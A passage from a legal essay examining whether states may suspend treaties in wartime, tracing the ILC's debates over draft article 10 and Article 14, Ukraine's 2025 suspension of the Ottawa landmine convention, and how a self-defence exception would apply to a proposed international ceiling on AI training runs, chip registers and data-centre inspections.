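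Yamada didn't think the comparison applied to other treaties, and there are good reasons to agree. The laws of war mostly protect people who didn't choose the war, such as prisoners, the wounded and civilians. A prisoner's claim to food doesn't depend on whether the prisoner's government was justified in fighting. But a treaty that opens air bases to foreign inspectors mainly protects the governments that signed it, and a government that starts a war has a much weaker claim to that protection.

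Draft article 10 also differs from the Geneva Conventions, which keep protection in place by giving the attacker and the defender the same duties and letting neither escape them by pointing to the war. The draft article would have given both sides the same opportunities to escape, which may remove protection for both at once.

Yamada added that treaties on warfare come into operation only when fighting starts, so it makes little sense to ask whether they "continue" during a war. The states that negotiated them have already decided what each side must do when it is attacked. States negotiating a peacetime treaty have usually not done this, so the law has to supply an answer, and it may take account of who caused the problem.

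Neutrality law is a second, weaker comparison. Djamchid Momtaz, who chaired the 2005 debate, opposed letting states call themselves "non-belligerent" instead of neutral because he thought doing so undermined the equal treatment of belligerents. Yet in 2007 members observed that Security Council decisions under Chapter VII can make neutrality impossible, so even in neutrality law equal treatment lasts only until a body with authority takes a side.

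How closely a limit on AI development resembles the laws of war depends on why the parties agreed to it. If they adopted a ceiling on training runs to preserve a military balance between themselves, it resembles the treaty on air bases. If they adopted it because an uncontrolled AI system could harm people in every country, it protects people who have no part in the war, and the argument for keeping it in force for both attacker and defender is much stronger. But draft article 10 would not have kept it in force, since it only gave both sides equal rights to suspend.

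### What the Commission said in 1963

Brownlie's wish to stay away from the law on force had a precedent. In 1963 the Commission decided to leave war out of what became the Vienna Convention, because it would have had to consider whether particular hostilities were legal, and it did not feel it could "conveniently" deal with that question in its work on treaties.

Three years later the Commission gave a different explanation. It said that international law must now regard hostilities between states as "an entirely abnormal condition", so the rules on their consequences did not belong among the general rules for normal relations. The treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, whom Brownlie quotes, called this attitude "perhaps rather high-minded". The explanation is also less helpful than the one from 1963, since states often need rules most for abnormal events.

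Brownlie concluded from a close reading of the 1963 statement that the Commission had never placed the subject outside the law of treaties, and had only found it inconvenient at the time. That seems right, but the statement creates a difficulty for his draft article 10. If a study of war and treaties inevitably raises the legality of the war, as the Commission thought, a text that declares legality irrelevant settles the question in favour of whichever side would have lost a ruling on it.

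### How the neutral rule lost

Opposition began almost at once. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2836th meeting* (2005) shows that on 11 May 2005 Constantin Economides complained that Brownlie had paid too little attention to the Charter. He wanted the text to start from the illegality of aggression and said that an aggressor should not be treated the same as a state defending itself. Six days later Daoudi asked the Commission to build on Articles 7 to 9 of the 1985 resolution. Enrique Candioti wanted an exception for self-defence and a rule taken from the resolution's article on aggressors, but without a detailed study of self-defence or aggression.

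Yamada based his objection on the law of treaties. He thought draft article 10 would be contrary to the Vienna Convention's rules against a state relying on its own default. This criticism was more damaging than Economides's because Brownlie had presented his whole project as part of the law of treaties and had modelled much of it on the Convention.

Draft article 10 stood unchanged through 2006, because Brownlie's second report dealt only with his first seven draft articles. His *Third report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2007) replaced the neutral rule with one that let a state acting in self-defence suspend an incompatible treaty. He took the new rule from the 1985 resolution, including its phrase about a later finding by the Security Council, but the Commission afterwards dropped that phrase.

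In the debate that followed, Brownlie described his original proposal more narrowly than he had written it. According to the International Law Commission, he said it meant that the illegality of a use of force did not affect whether war automatically or necessarily ended or suspended treaties. Read that way, the proposal added little to the principle that war has no such automatic effect, and hardly anyone would have objected to it. But the 2005 text covered every termination or suspension, not just automatic ones. The narrow version survives in Article 3 of the 2011 text, which applies to lawful and unlawful wars alike.

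Members called the replacement a step in the right direction, but some wanted a rule on the aggressor as well, and one suggestion was to make lawful wars an exception to the principle that war does not end treaties. Brownlie resisted, calling his new draft "a careful compromise" and warning that going further might take the Commission into "uncharted juridical territory". He also said he had deliberately kept controversial subjects such as the use of force separate from the project to protect it.

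His compromise conceded the less important point. A state under attack could already plead self-defence as an excuse for not performing a treaty, so it needed the new right less than its supporters supposed. The compromise did nothing about the stronger complaint, that an attacker could use its own war to escape its obligations.

The International Law Commission dealt with the lawfulness of a war in three separate articles of the text it adopted on first reading in 2008, on self-defence, Security Council decisions and aggressors. It explained in the commentary that the text should not give an aggressor any advantage. It left lawfulness out of the general factors for deciding whether a treaty survives, and it kept this arrangement in Articles 6 and 14 to 16 of the 2011 text.

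Neither commentary gives a reason for keeping legality out of the general factors, but the arrangement preserves part of Brownlie's idea. If legality were one of those factors, each government could cite the justice of its cause in every argument about a treaty's subject or the scale of the fighting. To rely on legality now, a government has to show that Article 14 covers its own conduct or that Article 15 covers its enemy's.

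One government, unnamed in the International Law Commission's record of July 2010, tried to reopen the question in its comments on the 2008 text. It asked the Commission to separate the effects of armed conflicts on treaties from the causes of those conflicts. Caflisch, by then the special rapporteur, replied that this amounted to deleting two of the draft articles, and that he obviously did not support it. The record lists these as 12 and 13, but draft article 12 concerned the resumption of treaties after a war, so he probably meant 13 and 15, on self-defence and aggressors. He gave no separate answer to the argument about certainty.

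### Whether neutrality rewards the attacker

The Commission answered the neutral view by arguing that equal treatment leaves the two sides unequal, because only one of them has broken the ban on force. A neutral rule would also give the attacker a practical advantage, because the attacker chooses the date of the war. A government planning an invasion could assemble chips and prepare an oversized training run while still observing a treaty ceiling, then invade and give notice of suspension the same day. Its victim would have the same right to suspend but no training run ready.

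A defender of draft article 10 could answer that the attacker would still have to show that war could suspend the treaty. If the parties had meant the ceiling to survive a war, neither could use the war to get out of it. That is a fair answer when a treaty's meaning is clear. Where it is unclear, a judge might want to infer that the parties never meant to let one of them get out by starting a war. Draft article 10 would apparently have ruled out that inference, because the legality of a party's conduct could make no difference.

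Yamada's comparison with the Vienna Convention is harder to answer. Under the Convention, a state that breaks a trade agreement with another state, and so causes a fundamental change of circumstances, cannot use that change to leave a different treaty between them. It would be odd if it could gain a ground for suspending that treaty by invading the other state. On this point the neutral view fails, and the Commission was right to adopt some version of Article 15.

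The argument about certainty is stronger, and the Commission's own commentaries support it. In 2008 the Commission accepted that if a party objected to a notice of suspension, the dispute would remain unresolved at least for the rest of the conflict. In 2011 it wrote that, without a Security Council determination of aggression, a state wishing to set a treaty aside may act under the ordinary rules in Article 4 and the articles that follow. But in the next paragraph of the commentary, it wrote that a state whose victim calls it an aggressor may no longer claim that right unless it derives no benefit, and then conceded that the state may claim it anyway. The Commission described the position until the Council decides as "in limbo".

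For most of a war, then, the rules on aggressors may work much as Brownlie's 2005 draft would have. They differ when the Security Council names an aggressor but orders nothing about its treaties. Article 15 then applies, whereas under the 2005 draft the finding would have changed nothing. The Council has rarely been willing to make such findings.

Under Article 14, the defender need not wait for the Security Council before suspending a treaty that obstructs its self-defence, so from the first day its position differs from the attacker's. But an attacker can falsely claim to be defending itself, and other states may not learn for years which claim was true. If the treaty governs trade, a court can award compensation afterwards. Compensation is much less useful when the treaty limits the size of training runs, because a later ruling that the suspension was unlawful would not take away what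 the state had learned to build.

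## Whether a victim of aggression may suspend an arms limit: Ukraine and the landmine ban

In July 2025 Ukraine suspended the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. Hardly anyone in the dispute that followed doubted that Russia was the aggressor. The dispute was over whether a victim of aggression may set aside an arms limit to defend itself.

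The treaty is the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, better known as the Ottawa Convention. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December. Under Article 1, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, or to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer them. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations.

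Article 20 lets a party withdraw if it notifies the other parties, the depositary and the UN Security Council and fully explains its reasons. Withdrawal takes effect six months later or, if the state is at war at that point, when the war ends. The convention has no clause on suspension.

### How Ukraine suspended the convention

Ukraine signed the convention in 1999 and ratified it in 2005. It reported a stockpile of about 6.4 million mines in 2006 and about 3.4 million in 2020, long after its deadline for destroying them all. These figures come from *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), which Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two officers in the legal department of Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote in a personal capacity for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. In 2016 and 2018, Ukraine asked for a solution to the difficulties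 of a party under attack from a state outside the convention. According to Zavorotko and Plotnikov, nobody responded.

Russia never joined the convention, and its forces have laid at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawing from the convention. Campaigners quickly pointed out that Article 20 prevented a withdrawal from taking effect during the war, and the government's bill provided for suspension instead. Parliament passed the bill on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting for it and no party opposed. Zelenskyy signed it the same day, and it came into force on 17 July. The process took only days and involved no public consultation, as Human Rights Watch complained in *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

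Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General, the convention's depositary, on 18 July. The one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention as a whole and announces that Ukraine has decided to suspend the landmine convention "as of July 17". The new law names Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental changes of circumstances.

Ukraine treated its suspension of the landmine ban as complete before it had formally notified anyone outside the country. This fits neither the Vienna Convention's three-month period for objections nor the looser timetable of the 2011 Articles.

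### The objections and the finding of December 2025

Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October, three months after the suspension date. Norway objected on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. France, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom also sent communications or made statements about the suspension.

Switzerland asked the Secretary-General to notify the other parties of its objection, as a depositary normally would, but he only passed it on to their next meeting, according to a statement by the Swiss delegation in Geneva (Permanent Mission of Switzerland, *Universalisation*, 2025). Ukraine's notice had gone out to every party within three days.

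The parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. Ukraine did not attend, as Abramson (2026) reported in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The meeting's *Final report* (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025) found that no party may suspend the convention or its own duties under it. The parties called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to engage further and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. They also listed Ukraine and Greece as the two parties in breach of the duty to destroy their mine stocks.

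This finding has weight because the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means. But the party most concerned was absent, and the meeting is not a court. The final report gives no reasons and does not discuss Article 62. It establishes what the other parties think the landmine convention permits, but leaves open whether general international law could ever release a state from it.

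In June 2026 Human Rights Watch told the parties, in its *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026), that several sources indicated that Ukraine had continued to use the mines since 2024, on an unclear scale, and that mines were being made inside the country. Ukraine had not filed its annual report, so outsiders could not check its stocks. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*, a country report on mine clearance, says Ukraine has committed the most serious violations in the convention's history, though it adds that Russia uses far more mines. As of August 2026 Ukraine had not given notice of withdrawal. On 3 December 2026, as the parties' annual meeting in Geneva was about to close, Global Rift reported that Ukraine still described the convention as suspended for the duration of the war.

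### The argument that self-defence must prevail

*Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025) quotes the statement the ministry issued on the day of the decree. The ministry argued that Russia is not bound by the convention and that its mass use of mines since 2022 has given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". It said Ukraine could not have foreseen this when it joined, and that the resulting unequal position "restricts its right to self-defence" under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The ministry called the decision political, but also "necessary and proportionate", which are the usual conditions on self-defence.

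This is very nearly the argument for Article 14, but the ministry didn't mention that article, and the law that followed relied on changed circumstances.

According to the bill's explanatory note, withdrawing from the convention would be inappropriate because Ukraine shares its aims and intends to comply again when the military threat has ended. Suspension would instead allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until then. Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that a state that has suspended a treaty must not obstruct its resumption, and they take Ukraine's choice as a sign that it wants to return.

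Suspension is the more modest step in that sense, but under the note it would last until the threat of attack or of danger to Ukraine's independence is removed. A country bordering Russia might feel that danger for decades after a ceasefire. Article 14 would not allow suspension for that long, because it covers only a state that is exercising its right of self-defence.

Zavorotko and Plotnikov also dispute the claim, often made by campaigners, that mines are militarily useless. Ukrainians don't believe it, having watched Russian minefields hold up their own army's offensive. The two officers add that keeping the ban would not spare civilians in any land that Russia captures, because Russian forces would mine it anyway, without records and without a convention to restrain them. So Ukraine had to weigh the harm from its own mines against the harm from a Russian advance. This is a serious point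 that critics of the suspension often overlook, but it depends on Ukrainian mines helping to stop such an advance, which the officers suggest but do not show.

In 1941 the United States gave up a convention on ship loading by citing the war as a fundamental change of circumstances. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that Ukraine probably can't do the same, because the landmine convention "was meant precisely for armed conflicts". Ukraine therefore needs to show a change beyond the war itself. The explanatory note cites the failure of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook not to use force against Ukraine, and an alleged Russian intention to exterminate the Ukrainian nation. Zavorotko and Plotnikov don't decide whether these are enough. But if a lawful need for self-defence could override the ban by itself, Ukraine would not have needed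 either argument.

### The argument that a limit written for war binds the victim too

On 7 July 2025, after the decree but before the suspension, the law professor Duncan Hollis examined Ukraine's position in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*. He accepted that Ukraine's claim to self-defence was "absolutely legitimate", but did not think it changed Ukraine's obligations, because the rules on how a state fights bind it even when it has a right to fight.

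Hollis then went through the other ways out and rejected each of them:

- Ukraine cannot invoke Russia's breach of the convention, because Russia is not a party to it. Even if it were, the Vienna Convention does not let a breach release a state from provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties.
- It cannot invoke changed circumstances, because the negotiators foresaw that war would tempt parties to leave and wrote a clause to stop them.
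- It cannot call the use of mines a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state obey the law, because countermeasures may not override humanitarian obligations of this kind.
- It cannot plead necessity, because the words "never under any circumstances" appear to exclude that plea.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic make a similar argument from the text in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025). They argue that the drafters took "under any circumstances" word for word from the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention, where the phrase has an established meaning that includes war. In their view, the ban on reservations shows that the drafters wanted no exceptions for particular states or wars. They add that Ukraine knew this when it ratified the treaty and is now trying to set it aside when civilians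 need it most. According to Global Rift, mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and at least 84 per cent of them were civilians.

The Swiss government based its objection mainly on the withdrawal clause. The Swiss Federal Council reasoned in *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that the convention delays any withdrawal until the end of a war and does not provide for suspension. Norwegian People's Aid welcomed the December finding in *States Parties Affirm* because accepting the suspension would have opened "a back door" for states to drop their obligations in wartime.

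The argument from the withdrawal clause is the hardest of these to answer. A state at war cannot leave the convention even with six months' notice and a full explanation to the Security Council. It would be very strange if the state could obtain the same freedom immediately, with one sentence and no explanation, by calling the step a suspension. Ukraine's best reply is that suspension is less drastic because it is temporary, but suspension and withdrawal have the same effect during a war, which is the period the clause addresses.

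The clause also makes no exception for a war against a state outside the convention. Hollis concludes that the negotiators did not design the obligations to depend on reciprocity, which directly answers the Foreign Ministry's complaint about an unequal position. When Ukraine joined, it knew that Russia had not, and it accepted that inequality.

### Kolb's doubts on both sides

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, reviewed the dispute in *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, published by the Lieber Institute in April 2026. He agrees with the objectors that Ukraine is still bound by the convention, but he is less sure than they are that it has no case for suspension.

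Kolb starts from the maxim that whoever can do more can do less. If a state may withdraw from the treaty, perhaps it may also take the smaller step of suspending it. But then the conditions on withdrawal also apply to suspension, which cannot take effect until the war ends. Kolb therefore regards Ukraine's suspension as postponed rather than void. This does not help Ukraine in practice, because it wants to use mines during the war and has promised to stop afterwards.

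Kolb is more open to the argument from changed circumstances. The conditions in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention are so strict that no international tribunal has found them met since the Convention came into force. Even so, Ukraine may have joined the landmine ban on the unspoken condition that it would not face an enemy free to use mines against it. Kolb also points out that Article 62 excludes only changes that the parties actually foresaw. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had argued that Ukraine could have foreseen some kind of war, but on Kolb's reading that is not enough to rule out the argument.

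Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the drafters specifically foresaw armed conflict involving a party, and Article 20 is good evidence that they did. Whether this defeats Ukraine's argument depends on how one describes the change of circumstances, because the drafters clearly foresaw war but may not have foreseen a full-scale invasion by a state that had promised not to attack and had stayed outside the ban. The critics probably have the better argument, because Article 20 covers any armed conflict and the drafters could have limited it.

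Kolb also distinguishes the ban on using mines from the bans on producing and stockpiling them, which matters for other arms treaties. He regards the landmine convention as mainly a disarmament treaty and only partly a treaty on the conduct of war. The ban on use belongs to the law of war, so perhaps a war cannot count as a change of circumstances for that ban. He doesn't extend this point to production and stockpiling.

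He argues that, in any case, Ukraine could not suspend the convention with immediate effect. The Vienna Convention prescribes a procedure that involves the other parties, and customary law requires at least consulting them. He calls it "quite uncertain" whether Article 62 applies, and complains that the depositary never addressed the point.

Kolb ends by warning that strict exit rules may discourage states from joining such conventions, because they fear giving an advantage to an enemy outside the treaty. There is some evidence for this, though it comes from states that left, not states that declined to join. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025. Because they were at peace, their withdrawals took effect between December and February. A clause that prevents withdrawal during a war gives a threatened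 government a reason to leave before one starts. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new parties since 2017, although neither has much reason to fear a land invasion.

### How Article 14 would have come out

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that Ukraine cannot use Article 62 of the Vienna Convention to escape a treaty because of war, since Article 73 keeps war out of the Convention. This is a reasonable objection to the ground that Ukraine chose, but it also weakens arguments like Kolb's, which starts from the rule that a state may suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the Convention. If the Convention does not deal with war, that closed list can hardly exclude a ground that comes from the law on war and treaties, such as the one the Commission set out in Article 14 of its 2011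 Articles.

Ukraine would have easily met the first condition of Article 14, since it was defending itself against an armed attack. The article also covers treaties with states outside the war, so Russia would not have needed to be a party to the ban. Any claim that the ban was incompatible with Ukraine's defence would have been disputed. Hollis notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and others believe anti-personnel mines offer little military advantage.

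The claim would probably have failed anyway, at least for the use of mines. Under Article 4, a treaty's own terms about wartime come first, and the landmine convention has two such terms, the words "never under any circumstances" and the clause that delays withdrawal. Even if a tribunal found these inconclusive because neither mentions suspension, self-defence would not prevail over provisions designed for armed conflict, which plainly include a ban on using a weapon.

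The bans on making and storing mines are less clearly protected from suspension, because they apply in peacetime and look more like ordinary arms control. But the promise "never under any circumstances" covers them too, and the clause on withdrawal applies to the whole convention. A right to produce mines would also do little for Ukraine if it could not use them.

Even a successful claim under Article 14 would not have covered everything that Ukraine suspended. The article applies only to obligations that obstruct a state's self-defence. The duties to clear mined land and help victims don't obstruct it, though the duty to publish the size of mine stocks might, if the figures were useful to Russia. Ukraine formally suspended the whole convention but kept clearing mines, and cleared considerably more mined land in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mine Action Review. Suspending only the prohibitions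 in Article 1 of the convention would have matched its conduct better.

Almost nobody mentioned Article 14 during the dispute. Ukraine's notice doesn't cite it, and the bill's critics and defenders both describe Article 62 as its legal basis. Kolb examines the possible grounds for suspension without referring to the 2011 Articles. Hollis cites the Commission's work on the subject once, as a reason to doubt that states can suspend humanitarian treaties in wartime.

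Ukraine's decision not to invoke Article 14 counts against the view that the article states customary law. Ukraine was a victim of aggression seeking to suspend an arms treaty, and its Foreign Ministry complained that the treaty restricted its self-defence. Yet the government relied on a Vienna Convention doctrine that no tribunal has accepted in decades. It may have done so partly because the Vienna Convention is a binding treaty and the Articles are not. Ukraine's lawyers may also have read the commentary and seen that Article 14 would not help them with a ban designed for war. In that case, Ukraine's choice had more to do with the nature of the landmine ban than with the legal status of Article 14. The December finding also concerned only one convention, and the meeting did not rule out that self-defence might justify suspending a different kind of treaty.

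### How far the case applies to limits on AI development

A ceiling on AI training runs would differ from the landmine ban in several ways, most of which would help a defender that wanted to suspend it. Russia never joined the landmine ban. If the United States and China agreed a ceiling and then fought each other, both would have accepted it, so the victim could not complain that it bound only one side. But if the attacker had secretly broken the ceiling, the victim could suspend it for material breach, a ground that Ukraine never had. The case would be much closer to Ukraine's if the attacker were a third country that had large data centres and had never joined the ceiling.

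States banned landmines because of what they do to civilians. Two of the arguments against Ukraine, those about breach and countermeasures, apply only to humanitarian obligations, so they would not apply to a ceiling on AI development that two rivals adopted to preserve a military balance. Such a ceiling would also limit building something, so it resembles the ban on producing mines more than the ban on using them. The law of war gives the production ban the least support, and the case against Ukraine there relies most on the convention's words "never under any circumstances". An AI treaty without such words would be much easier to suspend under Article 14.

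The reaction of other governments might differ even more under a treaty between two rivals. Switzerland objected to Ukraine's suspension while condemning Russia's invasion, and it had already approved 100 million Swiss francs for mine clearance in Ukraine. Hollis predicted that other parties would not go much beyond criticism, and so far they have not. Their objections are persuasive partly because they came from states that wanted Ukraine to survive. In a two-party treaty, the only state entitled to object would be the enemy, and few people would consider its reading of the law impartial.

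A treaty limiting AI development would create the same incentive to leave early. Russia's neighbours withdrew from the landmine convention while they were still at peace, when it allowed them to. A government that expected a war and feared that an AI ceiling would then bind it could do the same. A strict wartime rule might therefore lead some members to leave in the tense months when the treaty mattered most.

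Twenty weeks passed between Ukraine's notice and the finding that it had no effect, even though the parties already had an annual meeting scheduled and nobody needed to establish who had started the war. A treaty limiting AI development would face the same delay. A state that suspended the limit on the first day of a war could complete a large training run in that time.

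## When a limit on AI development is incompatible with self-defence

Suppose a country has accepted a ceiling on training runs, and a neighbour invades. The invaded country's generals want a stronger AI model than the ceiling allows. Under Article 14, the country may suspend the ceiling only "insofar as" the ceiling is incompatible with self-defence. If no one disputes that an attack took place, whether the country may suspend the ceiling depends on what "incompatible" means.

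On a narrow reading, a treaty is incompatible with self-defence only if performing it would prevent a necessary and proportionate act of defence. On a broad reading, any military disadvantage is enough. Suppose a country's air-defence software misses one missile in ten, and a larger model, which the treaty prohibits, would probably miss fewer. The broad reading allows suspension on that basis alone. Under the narrow reading, the government must also show that it could not get the same improvement lawfully, for instance by adapting a model it already has or buying more interceptors.

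### The case for each reading

The words "insofar as" favour the narrow reading, because they limit the right to suspend a treaty to the extent that it conflicts with self-defence. A Dutch court used a similar formula in 1948, when a man who wanted to marry argued that the war had ended a 1905 convention on marriage law. According to the International Law Commission, the court answered that suspension could arise only "in so far and for so long as" the convention's provisions had become untenable, and that they had not. The Commission thought the court was applying the rule on temporary impossibility, so the case is only a loose parallel.

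Caflisch also treated incompatibility as a question of fact. He told the International Law Commission in 2010 that a suspension might be unjustified because the treaty had not in reality prejudiced the right of self-defence. A government's sincere belief that a limit on AI development hampers its defence is therefore not enough to justify suspending the treaty.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, is stricter still. In its 1986 judgment on American military action against Nicaragua, it held that self-defence justifies only measures that are proportionate to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it. The same judgment dealt with a commercial treaty that allowed measures necessary to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court held that a measure must be necessary to protect those interests, and that merely tending to protect them is not enough. The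 broad and narrow readings differ in almost exactly this way. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, on American attacks on Iranian installations in the Gulf, the Court treated necessity as an objective test that leaves the state no discretion.

These tests don't fit training runs perfectly, because the Court developed them mainly for the use of force, and training a model is not a use of force. The Nicaragua judgment recognised that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. But a state bound by a ceiling has accepted such a rule, so it is reasonable to expect a better justification from it than a general wish to be stronger.

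Supporters of the broad reading can start from Article 51 of the UN Charter, which calls self-defence an "inherent" right. The Charter recognises this right rather than creating it, so a state should not be taken to have signed part of it away without clear words. The Court seemed to agree in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which the International Law Commission quotes at length. The Court did not think that environmental treaties could have been meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence. Caflisch also used loose wording in 2010, when he described the defender as a state "hindered" by its treaties, which is a much easier test to meet than being prevented from defending itself.

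However, the 1996 opinion supports the broad reading less than it first appears to. The Court asked whether the environmental treaties imposed "obligations of total restraint during military conflict", which implies that a treaty could impose them. It then said that states must take the environment into account when they assess necessity and proportionality, which are the tests the narrow reading uses.

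Some American courts have used an even looser test, whether a treaty provision is "incompatible with national policy in time of war". Governments set national policy, so this test comes close to letting them decide for themselves whether a provision is incompatible. Yet when the US Supreme Court applied it in 1947 to a treaty that let Germans inherit from Americans, it found no incompatibility.

The broad reading would leave little of arms control in wartime, because almost any arms limit puts some state at a disadvantage in a war. Ukraine's complaint about Russia's "asymmetric advantage" in landmines could be made about most of these limits. But a judge who applied the narrow reading very strictly would almost never find that a treaty prevented defence, because an army that lacks one tool can nearly always fight on with worse ones. The best test is probably whether the treaty blocks a particular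 measure that the defence needs and that no lawful alternative could replace.

### Using existing models and training stronger ones

No binding agreement limits AI development yet, so the test has to be applied to a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a full draft text. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the training of new models and some AI research. States could keep running existing models on monitored chips, and nothing in the draft appears to stop an army from using those models to plan operations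 or choose targets.

This rules out many of the claims a defender might make. A government usually doesn't need to suspend a limit on AI development in order to use AI in a war. Article 14 becomes relevant only if the government needs a model it does not have, or if the monitoring itself interferes with its defence.

Recent American policy is mostly about using models. In a memorandum of 9 January, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, ordered arrangements for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also launched a project on AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another that aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours. A month earlier, the department opened GenAI.mil, which offers AI models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime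 Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* adds that the department plans to run commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

These plans and targets suggest that the US armed forces expect to rely heavily on general commercial models, and that they could begin using a model soon after its release. But plans and targets are much weaker evidence than battlefield results, and these don't show that a newer model would have changed the course of any current war.

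The training itself need not take long either. The draft sets its ceiling at 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to reach that ceiling. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would need about three hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days. Collecting data and testing the model would take more time, perhaps months. Even so, a defender with large data centres could start a run in the first weeks of a war and use the result within a year. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is in its fifth year, so a new model would not necessarily arrive too late.

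It is harder to show that the new model is needed. Scher and colleagues point out that, before a model is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. They give this as a reason to limit computation instead of capability. It also means that, before training, a defending government can say only that larger models have usually been better, so it would satisfy the broad reading but probably not the narrow one.

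### A ceiling on training computation

Besides setting the main ceiling, the draft bans using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. New training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors may refuse. Smaller runs need no permission.

A defender would have the strongest case against the ceiling if it could name a specific threat. For example, the attacker might be breaking into the power grid through software flaws that existing models cannot find. If smaller runs and specialised tools had also failed, a larger run might be the only realistic way to protect the grid. A general claim that the enemy has better AI would be much weaker, unless the enemy got it by breaking the ceiling, and that breach would be a separate ground for suspension.

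A defender could still make considerable use of AI under the ceiling. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and states could continue to run them. Training a small model to recognise a new type of drone should fall well below the level that requires permission. The draft's technical body could also approve larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles. A defender could ask for such an exemption, but the United States and China could each veto it.

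The approval procedure is harder to justify than the ceiling. If the United States and China went to war, each would need the other's consent for a medium-sized training run, and would have to give the technical body access to all the code and training data. Even on the narrow reading, it is difficult to see why the victim of an attack should need the attacker's permission to train a model that the treaty otherwise allows.

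Suspending the procedure alone would meet this need, assuming that Article 11's conditions on partial suspension are met. The ceiling of 10^24 would stay in force. If the defender also had a good case against the ceiling, the words "insofar as" in Article 14 would limit the suspension to a run of roughly the size that the threat required, and would not release the defender from all limits for the rest of the war.

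### A register of chip clusters

Under the draft, each state must declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The declaration must give the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The state must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips normally requires 14 days' notice and approval. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China.

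In a war between those two countries, the attacker could use the register as a target list. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrating chips in declared facilities would make them easier for other states to disable. A defender that relied on its data centres for air defence would want to scatter and hide the chips, but complying with the treaty would prevent this. Because scattering and hiding them is an ordinary act of defence, this claim is stronger than most of those against the ceiling.

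It is less certain how much the secrecy would help. The attacker would already have the last version of the register. Very large data centres are also hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. The draft allows emergency transfers for security reasons, with notice as soon as practicable. The defender could therefore move its chips without suspending anything, but it could not keep their new location secret.

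A fairly small suspension would therefore be enough. The defender could stop concentrating its chips and reporting where they are, while still reporting how many it had and observing the ceiling. Other states would find it harder to check what the scattered chips were doing, but that difficulty comes with hiding them from attack. Even the narrow reading should allow this suspension.

### Inspection of data centres

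A government at war is unlikely to admit enemy officials to the buildings where it runs its military software, because they might learn what the computers were doing or sabotage them. The draft partly addresses this problem by allowing more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites. But the information collected under this arrangement still goes to both the United States and China.

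A defender could reasonably exclude the attacker's inspectors and stop the technical body from passing its data to the attacker. It would have a weaker case for excluding inspectors from neutral states, unless it had reason to think they were leaking information. If it excluded everyone, the other parties would have only its word that it was observing the ceiling.

Under this draft, suspending inspections alone would not be enough. If the technical body decides it can no longer verify how chips are being used, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or some other approved method must confirm that they stay off. A defender that expelled the inspectors would therefore have to shut down models it was already using lawfully, or suspend the shutdown clause as well. That clause is probably the one most clearly incompatible with self-defence, since it could disable a working air-defence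 system during an attack.

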